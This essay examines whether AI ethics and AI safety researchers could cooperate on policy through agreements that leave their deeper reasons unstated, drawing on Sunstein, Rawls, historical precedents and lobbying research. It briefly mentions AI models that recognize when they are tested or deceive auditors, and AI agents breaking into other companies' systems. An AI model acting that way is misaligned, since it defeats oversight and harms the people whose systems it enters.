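People who agree may all be mistaken, as Sunstein's examples of bad rules and bad analogies show. He also concedes that reasonable people who would have objected may have had no part in the agreement, and that people may have agreed under pressure. He grants that a just result matters more than agreement.

Some of these faults are harder to detect when people don't state their reasons. Suppose an employer and a union agree to reduce pensions for everyone hired after next year. The employer wants to save money and the union wants to protect its current members. Neither has to give its reason, and the future workers, who have the best objection, are not there to make it. If a current worker votes for the deal because she fears losing her job, her vote looks the same as that of a colleague who thinks the deal is fair.

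Leaving deeper reasons unstated can also shield bad ones from criticism. John Jeffries, Justice Lewis Powell's biographer, attributed Powell's support for *Roe* largely to personal experience, including his acquaintance with a young man who had accidentally killed a woman while attempting an illegal abortion. Few people think a judge's personal experience should determine what the Constitution protects. Sunstein could answer that the Court published legal reasons for its decision, and that critics can judge those reasons whatever Powell privately thought. But critics can judge published reasons only if they are detailed enough to test, and Sunstein wants judges to publish no more theory than the case requires.

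Sunstein allows judges to challenge people's deepest commitments when those commitments rest on a demonstrable error of fact or logic, when they deny the basic dignity of some human beings, or when the court cannot resolve a real problem without challenging them. He considers such cases relatively rare. That may be true of the daily work of courts, but the cases include some of the most important disputes in American history. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 protected slavery without using the word, so that slaveholders and opponents of slavery could sign the same text. Enslaved people had no part in the agreement. Ending slavery took a war and the kind of argument about human equality that the delegates had avoided.

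### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

Sometimes people keep an agreement only because they cannot get their way by force. John Rawls called such an agreement a modus vivendi and contrasted it with an overlapping consensus, which people support for their own moral or religious reasons.

His example was religious toleration. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where neither side could defeat the other, they might tolerate each other, but either would have stopped if it had become strong enough to suppress the other. Toleration becomes part of an overlapping consensus when both sides find grounds for it in their own faiths. They then support it even where they are in the majority.

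An incompletely theorized agreement differs from both:

| | Overlapping consensus | Incompletely theorized agreement | Modus vivendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people share | General principles of justice | A result or rule, usually with a narrow reason | Terms that each side prefers to open conflict |
| How deep the support goes | Each person's moral or religious outlook supports the principles | Each person thinks the result is right, with or without a theory | Each side accepts the terms out of self-interest |
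| What is likely to end it | A change in people's basic outlooks | A new fact or case that removes someone's reason | A change in the balance of power |

Sunstein says the two ideas are related because both are ways to achieve stability among people with different views of life. But Rawls was more interested in people who agree on abstractions while disagreeing about particulars, and Sunstein in people who do the reverse. Sunstein also doubts that citizens of real democracies agree on principles of justice as much as Rawls's idea requires.

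Even when people agree on principles, the principles may not constrain them much. Dorf discusses a book by Joseph Margulies, who argues that Americans have sincerely professed liberty, equality and justice while supporting repression, most recently during the war on terror. The lawyer David Cole replied that appeals to these ideals have more often led to progress. Both may be right about the history, but anyone relying on a shared principle would want to know whether to expect repression or progress.

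People who agree on a result have less room to reinterpret what they agreed to, but their support may depend on facts that change. For example, a law protecting endangered species may be backed both by people who value an obscure plant as a possible source of medicine and by people who believe in obligations to nature. The first group may lose interest once chemists can make the medicine without the plant, while the second will not. The coalition then shrinks, although nobody's values have changed and nobody has gained power.

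Rawls thought that people who accept a constitution because they are tired of fighting may find that it works, come to trust one another, and gradually adjust their own doctrines to it. People who begin with an incompletely theorized agreement might also come to agree on more than the result. But if they never discuss their reasons, they may go on misunderstanding one another.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and four colleagues from Cambridge and Beijing considered misunderstanding of this kind in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They used overlapping consensus to explain how Europe and North America could cooperate with East Asia on AI. Like Taylor, they thought people from different cultures could agree on norms of conduct while justifying them differently. Since they included practical standards for AI as well as broad principles, some of the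 agreement they hoped for is closer to Sunstein's kind than to Rawls's.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues also argued that misunderstanding accounts for more of the mistrust between these regions, and real disagreement about values for less, than people usually suppose. Western reports, for instance, often described China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, when it was a collection of separate programs. People who have misunderstood each other in this way need to talk more about their reasons, whereas Sunstein's judges get along by talking about them less. Ó hÉigeartaigh's group therefore recommended translating important documents, rotating conferences between continents, and exchanging students and researchers.

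## The argument for using such agreements in AI policy

Stix and Maas cite the paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh's group and suggest that incompletely theorized agreements could help the ethics faction and the safety faction cooperate in a similar way. They also cite Baum, who pointed out that measures to help society withstand catastrophes often bring benefits much sooner, so people can support them without agreeing on the deeper reasons.

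### The premises

Stix and Maas do not set out their argument as a list, but it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts have less influence on AI policy when they are divided than when they act together.
2. Experts have only a short time in which they can easily shape AI policy.
3. The two factions disagree less than they appear to.
4. The factions can support the same policies without first settling the disagreements that remain.
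5. The factions should therefore cooperate on selected policies.

Stix and Maas illustrate the harm of division with three historical cases, from nanotechnology, genetic engineering and missile defense, but they still treat the advantage of a united front as an assumption. They suspect that if the factions compete for policymakers' attention, policymakers will start to treat both as interest groups.

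The claim that time is short is a forecast about politics. In 2021 AI policy was a young field, and people had not yet settled how to frame its problems or which legal instruments to use. Stix and Maas expected this freedom to shrink as public perceptions and the interests of those involved became fixed. The political mood might also change, or other groups might organize faster around less beneficial ideas. Public discussion of AI was already shifting toward competition and arms races. These are reasons to expect the opportunity to pass, but they do not show how long it would last.

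Stix and Maas base their claim that the factions disagree less than they appear to on reasoning about the possible sources of disagreement, not on a survey. Later evidence gives the claim some support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 3,536 papers by how they dealt with the other field and found only 32 that mainly confronted it. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so. Open hostility was therefore rare in research papers, but most of the other papers hardly discussed the other field at all, which doesn't show that the two fields agree.

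The argument could hold without this claim. If people can cooperate without settling their disagreements, the size of those disagreements matters less. To refute the proposal, a critic would have to show that the factions were divided about the policies, even if they were already known to be deeply divided about the future of AI.

The conclusion therefore also requires that both factions want some of the same policies. Stix and Maas support this assumption by listing candidates, such as limits on military AI. They also assume that policy can improve AI's effects. To argue that the factions can cooperate without shared reasons, they rely mainly on precedents from constitutional law, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and health-care policy. These precedents are stronger evidence the more closely AI advocates resemble the people who made those earlier agreements.

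### Intractable disagreement and urgent problems

Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when people share an urgent practical problem but have an intractable disagreement. They call a disagreement intractable if it seems unlikely to be settled soon, or if people lack the time and capacity to work through it.

The two conditions overlap because lack of time can make a disagreement intractable. If a legislature votes on Friday, its factions cannot first resolve a dispute that would take them a month. Someone who denies that AI policy is urgent therefore has reason to doubt that either condition holds.

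Stix and Maas admit that their proposal relies on their own judgment that AI issues are urgent and the underlying debates intractable. They accept that others may contest this, but they expect many people in AI policy to share their sense of urgency. At the end of his Tanner Lectures, Sunstein similarly admits that people who follow his advice have to accept at least one general theory, which is that they should seek incompletely theorized agreements. He concedes that accepting it is controversial. The lawyer and the safety researcher who both want outside audits can keep quiet about their reasons, but they have to agree that it is better to ask for audits now than to keep arguing about which danger is greater.

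People with quite different priorities have since said that some action is urgent. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on present harms, wrote that highly capable models "already demand urgent governance". Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term while strengthening government. Both would presumably agree that governments should prepare quickly, but not that governments should quickly adopt every rule the two factions might support.

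Whether the disagreements are intractable depends partly on what they are about. In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI since 2018. They used language models to break each opinion into premises about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which the speakers disagreed.

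On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. Koçak and colleagues separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear once people settled the root. On average, 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts and only 11% values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

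Speakers often leave their values unstated, so an analysis of what they say could miss disagreements about values. The language models tried to fill in missing premises, but that required guesswork. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which experts with opposing views of AI risk worked together for months. That project also found that the experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and it brought them little closer to agreement.

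Evidence can resolve a disagreement about forecasts, while a disagreement about values may never end. But the evidence may come too late for a decision that legislators have to make this year. People who reach an agreement while still disagreeing about forecasts therefore have a reason to revisit the agreement as they learn more.

However, the podcast guests were optimists and pessimists about AI, not members of the ethics and safety factions. Their disagreements also involved values more on some subjects than on others. About a third of their disagreements about AI's effect on human relationships concerned values, although the sample was small. An agreement about AI companions may therefore have to bridge a different kind of dispute from an agreement about dangerous models.

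### What the factions disagree about

Stix and Maas call their account of the disagreements a first attempt. They start with how much uncertainty people will tolerate. Two people might both think there is a one in a hundred chance that companies will lose control of a new kind of AI. One may consider that more than enough reason to restrict it, while the other wants better evidence before governments do anything so drastic. Stix and Maas accept that a difference like this may be hard to resolve.

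People also disagree about what counts as evidence, so they may interpret the same failure of an AI model differently. One of the confrontational papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found argued that fears of losing control assume abilities that systems in use often lack. A safety researcher might reply that forecasts are meant to cover systems that nobody has built yet. More records of today's failures will not settle that dispute unless both sides first agree on what such records can show.

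Stix and Maas concentrate on practical disagreements but also mention values. Roytburg and Miller write that the safety faction treats the problem as one of control, while the ethics faction treats it as one of justice. Some ethics researchers complain that concern about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, and so postpones justice for them. This complaint combines a value with the factual claim that more attention to one danger leaves less for the other. People could share the value and still doubt the claim.

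Values also seem to be where researchers in the two fields most often engage with each other. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, moral reasoning was a subject of about 31% of the confrontational papers and about 31% of the papers that seriously tried to connect the two fields, compared with 10% of the papers that mostly ignored the other field. Some researchers applied safety methods to the question of whose values an AI system should follow. Others doubted that anyone could combine people's conflicting values into a single target.

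Stix and Maas think the most important disagreements for their purposes are about whether present harms have lasting effects and whether today's policies can influence later systems. Members of the safety faction may discount present harms if they expect the effects to fade or to matter little compared with much larger changes. Stix and Maas answer that present harms can leave society more vulnerable to later dangers. They also expect surveillance, job losses and military uses to become more disruptive as AI improves.

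Others may think it is too early for useful policy, because future AI will work differently or the relevant laws will have changed by then. Stix and Maas doubt that many people hold this view firmly. They also point out that when a new problem arises suddenly, officials often have to use whatever rules they already have. An old rule may be only second-best, but using it can be better than waiting for a new one.

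Progress since 2021 has greatly weakened the case for waiting. When Stix and Maas wrote, it was very uncertain whether existing methods could produce highly advanced AI, and some researchers expected machines to match people within fifty years. By late 2026, AI agents had broken into other companies' computer systems, and the head of Anthropic was warning about what AI might do within a year. A law passed now would apply to systems that already worry the safety faction.

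Fast progress can also make a law obsolete sooner. Sunstein warns that rules are likely to be inaccurate when circumstances change quickly. His example is a statute that sets emission limits for coal-fired power plants, because new technology would soon make the limits outdated. He suggests giving such decisions to an institution that can change them rapidly. An AI law that names a particular test can become outdated in the same way. The factions could instead ask for an agency with power to update the test, but that might only postpone their argument about what the test should contain.

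AI progress has had a less clear effect on the dispute about present harms. Companies now sell models that people use for both surveillance and cyberattacks, so the two factions are often worried about the same product. But people who expect far more powerful AI within a few years have less reason to worry about harms that build up slowly. They may think a major upheaval in three years matters more than biased hiring software that widens inequality over twenty. Expecting powerful AI sooner can make the safety faction keener on policy in general but less interested in some policies the ethics faction wants.

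### Judges and advocates

Other scholars had already applied Sunstein's idea outside the courts. In *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, Berg (2019) argues that people can use such agreements to make social progress over time, even if they don't fully agree on what an ideal society would look like. She also raises the problem of the second best: a step that would be part of an ideal arrangement may make things worse while other faults remain. An audit requirement, for example, might make AI safer but drive small companies out of the market. This could leave someone who mainly fears the power of large companies worse off, even though she would want audits in a better world.

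Advocates, unlike judges, can walk away. The judges in the cracked-foundations case have to decide whether the blasting company pays. If they refused to rule, the homeowner would get nothing, which is what the company wants. The lawyer who wants audits can leave the coalition, campaign alone or support a different bill. She has reason to stay only while she expects to gain more from the joint proposal than from her other options.

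Judges can also put their agreement into effect themselves, but two advocates who agree on a bill still have to persuade legislators, who may change the part that mattered most to one of them. Each advocate has to consider in advance which changes would end their support.

Appeal court judges usually work from facts that a trial court has found. They may disagree about why the blasting company should pay, but they know that its explosives cracked the foundations. The two factions disagree about what AI will do, so they may also disagree about whether a policy will work. Stix and Maas explicitly extend incompletely theorized agreement to scientific uncertainty. Perhaps the closest legal precedent is the US Sentencing Commission, whose members also lacked important facts. But Congress had instructed them to write guidelines, and they could start from past sentences, whereas the AI factions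 have no instruction to agree and no comparable record.

Advocates have less reason than judges to avoid general theories. They recruit members and donors by explaining why their cause matters, and they may lose supporters if they stop. Sunstein sees no taboo on such theories in democratic politics, but he adds that citizens, like judges, have limited time and must live with people who disagree with them. Advocates can also leave a theory out of a joint letter and defend it elsewhere.

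Some of Sunstein's seven reasons for agreement without theory apply well to AI advocates. Advocates have limited time, and nobody could settle the dispute over existential risk before a vote on a bill. They may also notice more of what matters if they start with a concrete proposal. A researcher who thinks only about loss of control might learn from a lawyer that an auditor should also test how a model treats job applicants.

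The argument from respect only partly applies. The researcher can support the lawyer's request for audits without belittling the harms she cares about, and she can do the same for him. But advocates also owe the public an honest account of the risks. If she thinks his estimate of extinction risk is baseless and likely to mislead legislators, she may have good reason to say so.

People have less need to act despite disagreement when they can act separately. If the factions fail to agree, two separate campaigns may still succeed. A legislature's timetable can pressure the factions, but it cannot make them support the same bill.

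Narrow reasons protect the losing side less in politics than in court, because advocates, unlike judges, cannot impose their reasons on anyone. Within a coalition, though, they let each faction support a bill without conceding that its own concern matters less. The factions may have to word the bill's purpose carefully, because if it mentions only catastrophic risk, the officials who apply the bill may give discrimination little attention.

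The argument from moral change is stronger for some kinds of policy than for others. A court can abandon a poor analogy when judges see its faults in a new case, but a statute usually stays in force until legislators change it. The factions would keep more of the flexibility Sunstein wants if they agreed on a standard that an agency or committee reviews regularly.

Advocates do not have to follow precedent, but they may find it useful to start from an existing law that both factions support, such as one against discrimination.

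Unlike a judge, who can usually prefer the narrowest reason that decides the case, an advocate has to ask each time whether the joint policy is worth the money and attention it requires and the limits it puts on her freedom to explain her cause.

### The expected benefits

Stix and Maas expect cooperation to bring four practical benefits:

1. The public would be less confused about AI policy.
2. Policymakers would receive integrated proposals from an epistemic community, a network of experts whose shared understanding of a problem gives them influence.
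3. The factions could help write rules that do not depend on further progress in AI and would still work if it came.
4. They could deal better with problems that cross fields. Health care, the military and online content moderation often face versions of the same problem.

People who agree only on a policy may not form an epistemic community in this sense, because they lack a shared understanding of the problem. Suppose a legislator asks the lawyer and the researcher why developers need outside auditors, and they give different answers. The legislator may be impressed that two such different people want the same rule, or may wonder what the auditors are for.

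The factions could present a joint list of demands without discussing their differences much. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence". They accept that it can help groups present a united front to regulators, but warn that problems that fall between the two fields may go unnoticed. They prefer "critical bridging", in which people state their differences openly while working on shared problems.

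Durable rules probably require some of that discussion. The lawyer knows how companies avoid existing rules against discrimination, and the researcher can ask whether an audit would detect a problem in a model that recognizes when someone is testing it. If each only adds a demand to the list, one of them may propose a rule that fails for a reason the other could have explained.

Stix and Maas think a variety of approaches is generally good for research, and they do not ask the factions to merge or ignore their differences. They expect some policies to matter to only one faction, which can still campaign for those policies on its own.

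## Whether a united front gains more influence

Stix and Maas use three historical examples to illustrate their assumption that a united front gains more influence. They think nanotechnology researchers lost influence because of a public quarrel, while molecular biologists in the 1970s and opponents of missile defense gained influence by cooperating. The examples support the assumption only if unity or division caused these changes in influence. They support it most strongly if the people who united had different reasons for doing so, as the two AI factions would.

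### The dispute over nanotechnology

The American engineer Eric Drexler had argued since the 1980s that people would one day build molecule-sized machines that could assemble products atom by atom. He also warned that they might copy themselves out of control. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, thought Drexler's machines were physically impossible. *Chemical & Engineering News* published their debate on December 1, 2003. It became bitter, and Smalley accused Drexler of scaring children.

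According to Stix and Maas, disputes like this left the public with a caricature of the field, and researchers missed a chance to involve politicians in developing nanotechnology responsibly. However, the researchers did not lose funding. The US National Science Foundation's first nanotechnology program had about $6 million in 1991. Two days after the debate appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorizing $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years, including research on its social and ethical effects.

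It is also unclear how far the researchers caused their own division. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, found that media explaining science to a broad audience reduced a complex set of uncertainties to two opposing views and helped make Drexler and Smalley the main figures in the debate. Even if other researchers had agreed with one another, journalists might still have written about the two men. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, even doubts that nanotechnology was a new scientific field. If he is right, there may never have been one community to divide.

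The best evidence of harm may be that politicians misunderstood what they were funding. The New Atlantis (2004), which was sympathetic to Drexler, reported that lawmakers who discussed the industrial potential of nanotechnology were thinking of his molecular machines, not of products such as stain-resistant trousers. But Drexler and Smalley could not have corrected this misunderstanding with a united front, because they disagreed about whether the machines could exist. Neither was withholding support from a policy that both wanted. Their quarrel shows that experts can confuse the public by arguing, but not that they would have gained influence by agreeing on a policy for different reasons.

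### The Asilomar conference

In 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. The following February, about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether the work could resume. They agreed that most of it could, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

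Unity probably mattered here, because if a few prominent laboratories had ignored the pause, others would have had little reason to keep to it. But the biologists ran the experiments, so they could carry out much of the agreement themselves, whereas most AI advocates do not run the laboratories they want to restrain. The National Institutes of Health could also require the researchers it funded to follow the guidelines.

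The participants were also much more alike than the AI factions. In *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, the lawyer Harold Green recalls being one of only five non-scientists invited. The scientists disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were, but nearly all of them wanted the research to continue. They also had reason to worry about the consequences of failing to agree. In a case study of the conference, Katja Grace discusses the risks of legal liability and later control by legislators.

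The organizers made agreement easier by limiting the meeting to laboratory safety and leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Sunstein would recognize this as a way to help people agree, since scientists who disagree about altering human genes can still agree on how to seal a laboratory. But the organizers, not the wider public, decided which questions could wait. *CRISPR Democracy*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology about newer gene-editing methods, criticizes treating a "mythic" memory of Asilomar as a model and recommends rethinking how science relates to democracy instead. Hurlbut (2025) writes in *Taking responsibility* that the conference's legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation, not the specific rules it produced.

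People who had no part in the conference soon reopened the question. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents to study them. The panel recommended allowing the work with a few extra safeguards. The biologists' rules therefore held up fairly well under outside review, at least on safety. Nobody knows whether the biologists would have agreed so quickly if weapons had also been on the agenda.

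Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a profession can influence policy by agreeing on narrow rules. But it is weak evidence that people with different priorities gain influence by uniting, because the organizers excluded some of the questions on which those priorities differed most.

### The experts behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing missiles that could shoot down other missiles. Many American experts thought these defenses would make nuclear war more likely. If a country could stop most of the missiles its enemy fired back, it would have less to fear from striking first, and the enemy would probably build more missiles to get through. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited each to two defended sites.

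In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that American experts developed the ideas behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The US government chose those ideas as the basis for negotiations, and they spread to the Soviet Union. He describes the experts as "an aggregation of several factions" that found common ground against their rivals.

Some of the alliances he mentions come close to what Stix and Maas have in mind. Scientists who generally favored disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy had a radically different vision of peace from the arms controllers but sometimes helped them. People who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and people who wanted to keep them as a deterrent could both support limits on missile defense.

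But these experts apparently agreed on more than the policy. Adler calls the arms controllers an epistemic community, which he defines as a group whose members share both values and beliefs about causes. Their factions could want different things in the long run and still expect missile defenses to have the same effects. The AI factions, by contrast, often disagree about what AI will do.

American experts as a whole were not united either. Albert Wohlstetter, whose RAND Corporation studies had made the vulnerability of bombers a central concern of nuclear strategy, publicly defended a missile defense system in 1969. The Senate let that system go ahead by a single vote. The arms controllers' ideas later prevailed in the treaty even though other prominent experts opposed them, so a group may not need to unite a whole field to have influence.

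The effect of unity is also hard to separate from the experts' other advantages. Several of them advised presidents directly, including Jerome Wiesner, who served on Eisenhower's science advisory committee and became Kennedy's science adviser. Residents near the planned missile sites protested, which gave politicians another reason to consider limits. The Soviet government also had to want a treaty. A united group without any of these advantages might have achieved much less.

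### What an epistemic community shares

Stix and Maas hope that policymakers will see the factions as an epistemic community, a term that the political scientist Peter Haas defined in an influential article. According to Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, an epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognized expertise who have four things in common:

1. They share values that give them a reason to act.
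2. They share beliefs about what causes the problems they study, and so about what different policies would do.
3. They use the same standards to judge whether a claim is true.
4. They apply their knowledge to a common set of policy problems.

Haas uses the first two conditions to distinguish epistemic communities from other groups:

| | Shared beliefs about causes | No shared beliefs about causes |
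|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| No shared values | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

If the ethics and safety factions agreed on a policy, they would meet only the fourth condition. They disagree about causes, and often about what counts as evidence. They share some values, since neither wants people to suffer discrimination or die in a catastrophe, but they rank those dangers differently. Haas also classifies groups by whether they have common interests and an agreed body of knowledge. An alliance of the two factions better fits his category of groups with common interests but disputed knowledge, which consists of interest groups, social movements and bureaucratic coalitions.

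The difference affects how experts respond to new evidence. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if they learn that their beliefs about causes were wrong, but he does not expect this of interest groups. Suppose someone shows that outside auditors cannot detect deception in advanced AI models. The safety researcher who wanted audits for that purpose might lose interest in them, while the lawyer would still want them because they can reveal discrimination. A legislator who thought the two were giving the same expert advice would learn that they were relying on different claims.

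Research on epistemic communities gives little support to the idea that an agreement without shared reasons would gain influence. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, suggests that more cohesive communities have more influence, which resembles the premise of Stix and Maas. But she offers this as a hypothesis, and she complains that most research looks at single cases instead of comparing them. She also thinks experts lose authority if their policy goals come from anything but their expertise. If cohesion includes shared beliefs about causes, the factions could not become cohesive by leaving those beliefs out of the discussion.

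Haas also describes looser, short-term alliances, which he thinks are common. When governments were trying to control pollution in the Mediterranean, several groups of natural scientists allied with an epistemic community of ecologists. They shared some but not all of the ecologists' policy concerns and beliefs about causes. One of the AI factions might similarly support the other on a particular measure without claiming to share its whole view.

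The influence of even real epistemic communities depends on political conditions. Policymakers are most likely to consult them when a problem is uncertain, especially after a shock, and may do so only to justify a policy they already prefer. Haas also draws a warning from a study of the British and American economists who helped plan the postwar economy, whose agreement affected only matters far from political conflict. Governments are uncertain about AI, but AI is no longer far from political conflict.

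### Lobbying by unlike groups

The factions would be a coalition rather than an epistemic community, so research on lobbying coalitions is a better guide to what they could achieve. Early studies found either no relationship or a negative one between lobbying in a coalition and success. Later researchers asked which kinds of coalition succeed, and many found that coalitions of unlike groups had an advantage.

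The political scientist Robin Phinney gave three reasons for this advantage in *Strange Bedfellows*, a 2017 book on American social policy. Dissimilar groups can combine different methods and contacts. Their joint support shows that a proposal appeals to more than one narrow interest. And because such a coalition is hard to hold together, legislators may infer that its members really care about the proposal.

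None of these reasons requires the members to share a motive. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislators and their staff save effort by judging a coalition's credibility rather than the content of its arguments. If so, the lawyer and the safety researcher may lose little influence by giving different reasons for audits, as long as the legislator finds them both credible.

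In his 2017 dissertation, *Prioritized Interests*, Geoffrey Lorenz asked why congressional committees address some problems and ignore others. Most bills never get past a committee. In a 2020 article based on organizations' positions on more than 4,700 bills, he found that committees favored bills with support from a wide range of industries and causes. Neither the number of supporters nor the campaign contributions from the interests they represented made much difference.

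His data came from a nonprofit that recorded interest groups' public statements on only about a fifth of the bills introduced, chosen partly for their prominence. This selection could matter a great deal, because a European study found that the value of diversity depends on how much attention an issue gets.

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) examined 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She compared how often coalitions of similar groups and more diverse coalitions, such as those that included both businesses and campaigning organizations, got the policy they wanted. The more diverse coalitions succeeded significantly more often on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less often on issues that attracted few.

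Junk's explanation is that policymakers worry more about lacking broad support when many groups are watching. Competition also gives coalition members a stronger reason to overcome their differences. On an obscure issue, members still have to negotiate with partners unlike themselves and risk their reputations by appearing with them, but policymakers care less about the result.

Officials who write detailed regulations may respond differently from legislators. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied comments that organizations cosigned on nearly 350 rules that US federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organizations, but did not favor those from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to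 Lobbying Coalitions*, suggest that bipartisanship may help in another way, because groups may contribute more to a coalition if they see support from both parties as a sign that it will win.

Diversity may also help less than money or expertise. PoliSciData summarizes research on rulemaking advocacy for people who face several disadvantages at once, such as poor women from racial minorities. Joining a coalition did not by itself predict influence, but the coalition's diversity and financial capacity did. Nelson and Yackee found in 2012 that coalitions influenced federal rules when their members agreed on a position and could supply technical information. The AI factions can probably supply information more easily than money.

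### Evidence from California

Recent evidence from California gives a better idea of the effect's size. For every bill in the state legislature, committee staff list the organizations that have written in support or opposition. The lists for 33,176 bills between 1997 and 2018 let researchers compare each bill's supporters with its outcome. Organizations on the same side count as a coalition even if they never spoke to one another.

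A diversity score measures how evenly a bill's supporters are spread across 14 types of organization, such as businesses, unions and government bodies. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squares of each type's share of the coalition. If all the supporters are businesses, the score is 1 − 1² = 0. If half are businesses and half are unions, it is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5.

A full-point increase in the score was associated with about 20% to 25% higher odds that a bill would pass the legislature, with other factors held equal. No real coalition can gain a full point, so the practical effect is smaller. A coalition that went from one type of organization to an even mix of two would gain half a point, which corresponds to roughly 10% to 12% higher odds. A bill with a 60% chance of passing would then have about a 62% or 63% chance. Each additional supporter was associated with 1% to 3% higher odds.

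Diversity helped large coalitions less than small ones. In a closer analysis, it had no clear effect at any size on coalitions without a group representing a racial minority. Coalitions that included such a group benefited from diversity when they were small. The minority groups benefited from large, diverse coalitions only when the members had often been on the same side before. The AI factions have little history of working together, so they might have to cooperate on several smaller measures before a large coalition brought them much benefit.

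### How far the findings apply to AI

All these figures are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way. A bill that helps many people is likely both to attract many kinds of supporters and to pass. Legislators may also weaken a bill until few organizations object, which would broaden its support without the coalition persuading anyone. Researchers can control for a bill's subject and author, but they cannot easily measure how good or popular it was to begin with.

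The studies also mostly measure diversity by type of organization, industry or cause, not by people's reasons for supporting a policy. Two nonprofits, one worried about discrimination and the other about extinction, might count as the same type. Their coalition would then look less diverse than one between a nonprofit and a business that agreed completely about AI. Lorenz's measure might distinguish the two nonprofits because he considered causes, but a legislator might see both simply as critics of the AI industry and learn little from their joint letter. The factions might therefore gain more by recruiting a union, a church or a business association than by allying with each other.

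If Junk's findings hold for AI, a broad coalition is most useful on a prominent bill that many companies are lobbying against. It may not be worth the effort when a few specialists are deciding how a technical standard should define a test. Yet Stix and Maas are particularly interested in measures of that kind, where the factions might find it easiest to agree but where cooperation may add the least influence.

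The factions may not need a joint campaign to get some of the benefit. The organizations in the California lists only had to write in on the same side. The lawyer and the safety researcher could each send the legislature a letter supporting audits and explain their own reasons in full. A legislator might even be more impressed if they had not coordinated, since two people who reached the same conclusion independently are better evidence for it than two who negotiated a common text.

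## The policies the agreement was meant to support

The two factions need a policy they both want before they write to a legislator, whether jointly or separately. Stix and Maas expected to find such policies in four areas, which were the publication of AI research, military AI, disinformation, and people's freedom from manipulation and surveillance. In each area, people have adopted or proposed measures specific enough to vote on. Some of this work began before the 2021 paper, and there is little sign that the paper caused the rest. But the measures show where the two factions actually want the same things, and whether they worked for them together.

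### Publishing research that others could misuse

AI researchers usually publish their methods, and many also publish their code and models. The ethics faction worries that people will use this work to commit fraud or spread misinformation. The safety faction worries more that researchers in the habit of publishing everything will do the same with a system that could cause a catastrophe. Both factions could therefore support a rule that requires researchers to consider misuse before they publish.

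NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced such a rule in 2020. Every submitted paper had to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible effects on society. Ethics reviewers examined some papers that other reviewers had flagged. The organizers rejected four of the more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

People with different concerns contributed to this experiment. In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and several colleagues had proposed that peer reviewers expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do. They were thinking mostly of harms that were already visible, such as lost jobs and invasions of privacy. After NeurIPS announced its requirement, another group published a guide to writing the statements. The group included Jan Leike, who worked on the safety of advanced AI at DeepMind, and Allan Dafoe,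 who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The two groups did not have to agree on which harms mattered most, because researchers chose which harms to discuss in their own papers.

Authors could also use this freedom to write very little. Carina Prunkl and several others who had worked on the guide warned in 2021 that such a requirement could trivialize ethics if researchers treated it as a formality. Some researchers may also have had nothing useful to write, because someone who proves how quickly a type of algorithm can learn may not know who will use the result or for what.

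In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that covered reproducibility and other matters. One item required authors to report whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society, but reviewers were not supposed to reject a paper just because the answer was no. Later versions added a question about safeguards for models and data with a high risk of misuse. That question is closer to what the safety faction wants than the original statement was, but an author can still publish a risky model and report that it has no safeguards.

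The checklist also has little effect on the most capable models, because companies make them and can release them without submitting a paper. OpenAI drew attention to this problem in February 2019, when it published only a small version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. Some researchers complained that they could not check this claim without the full model. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

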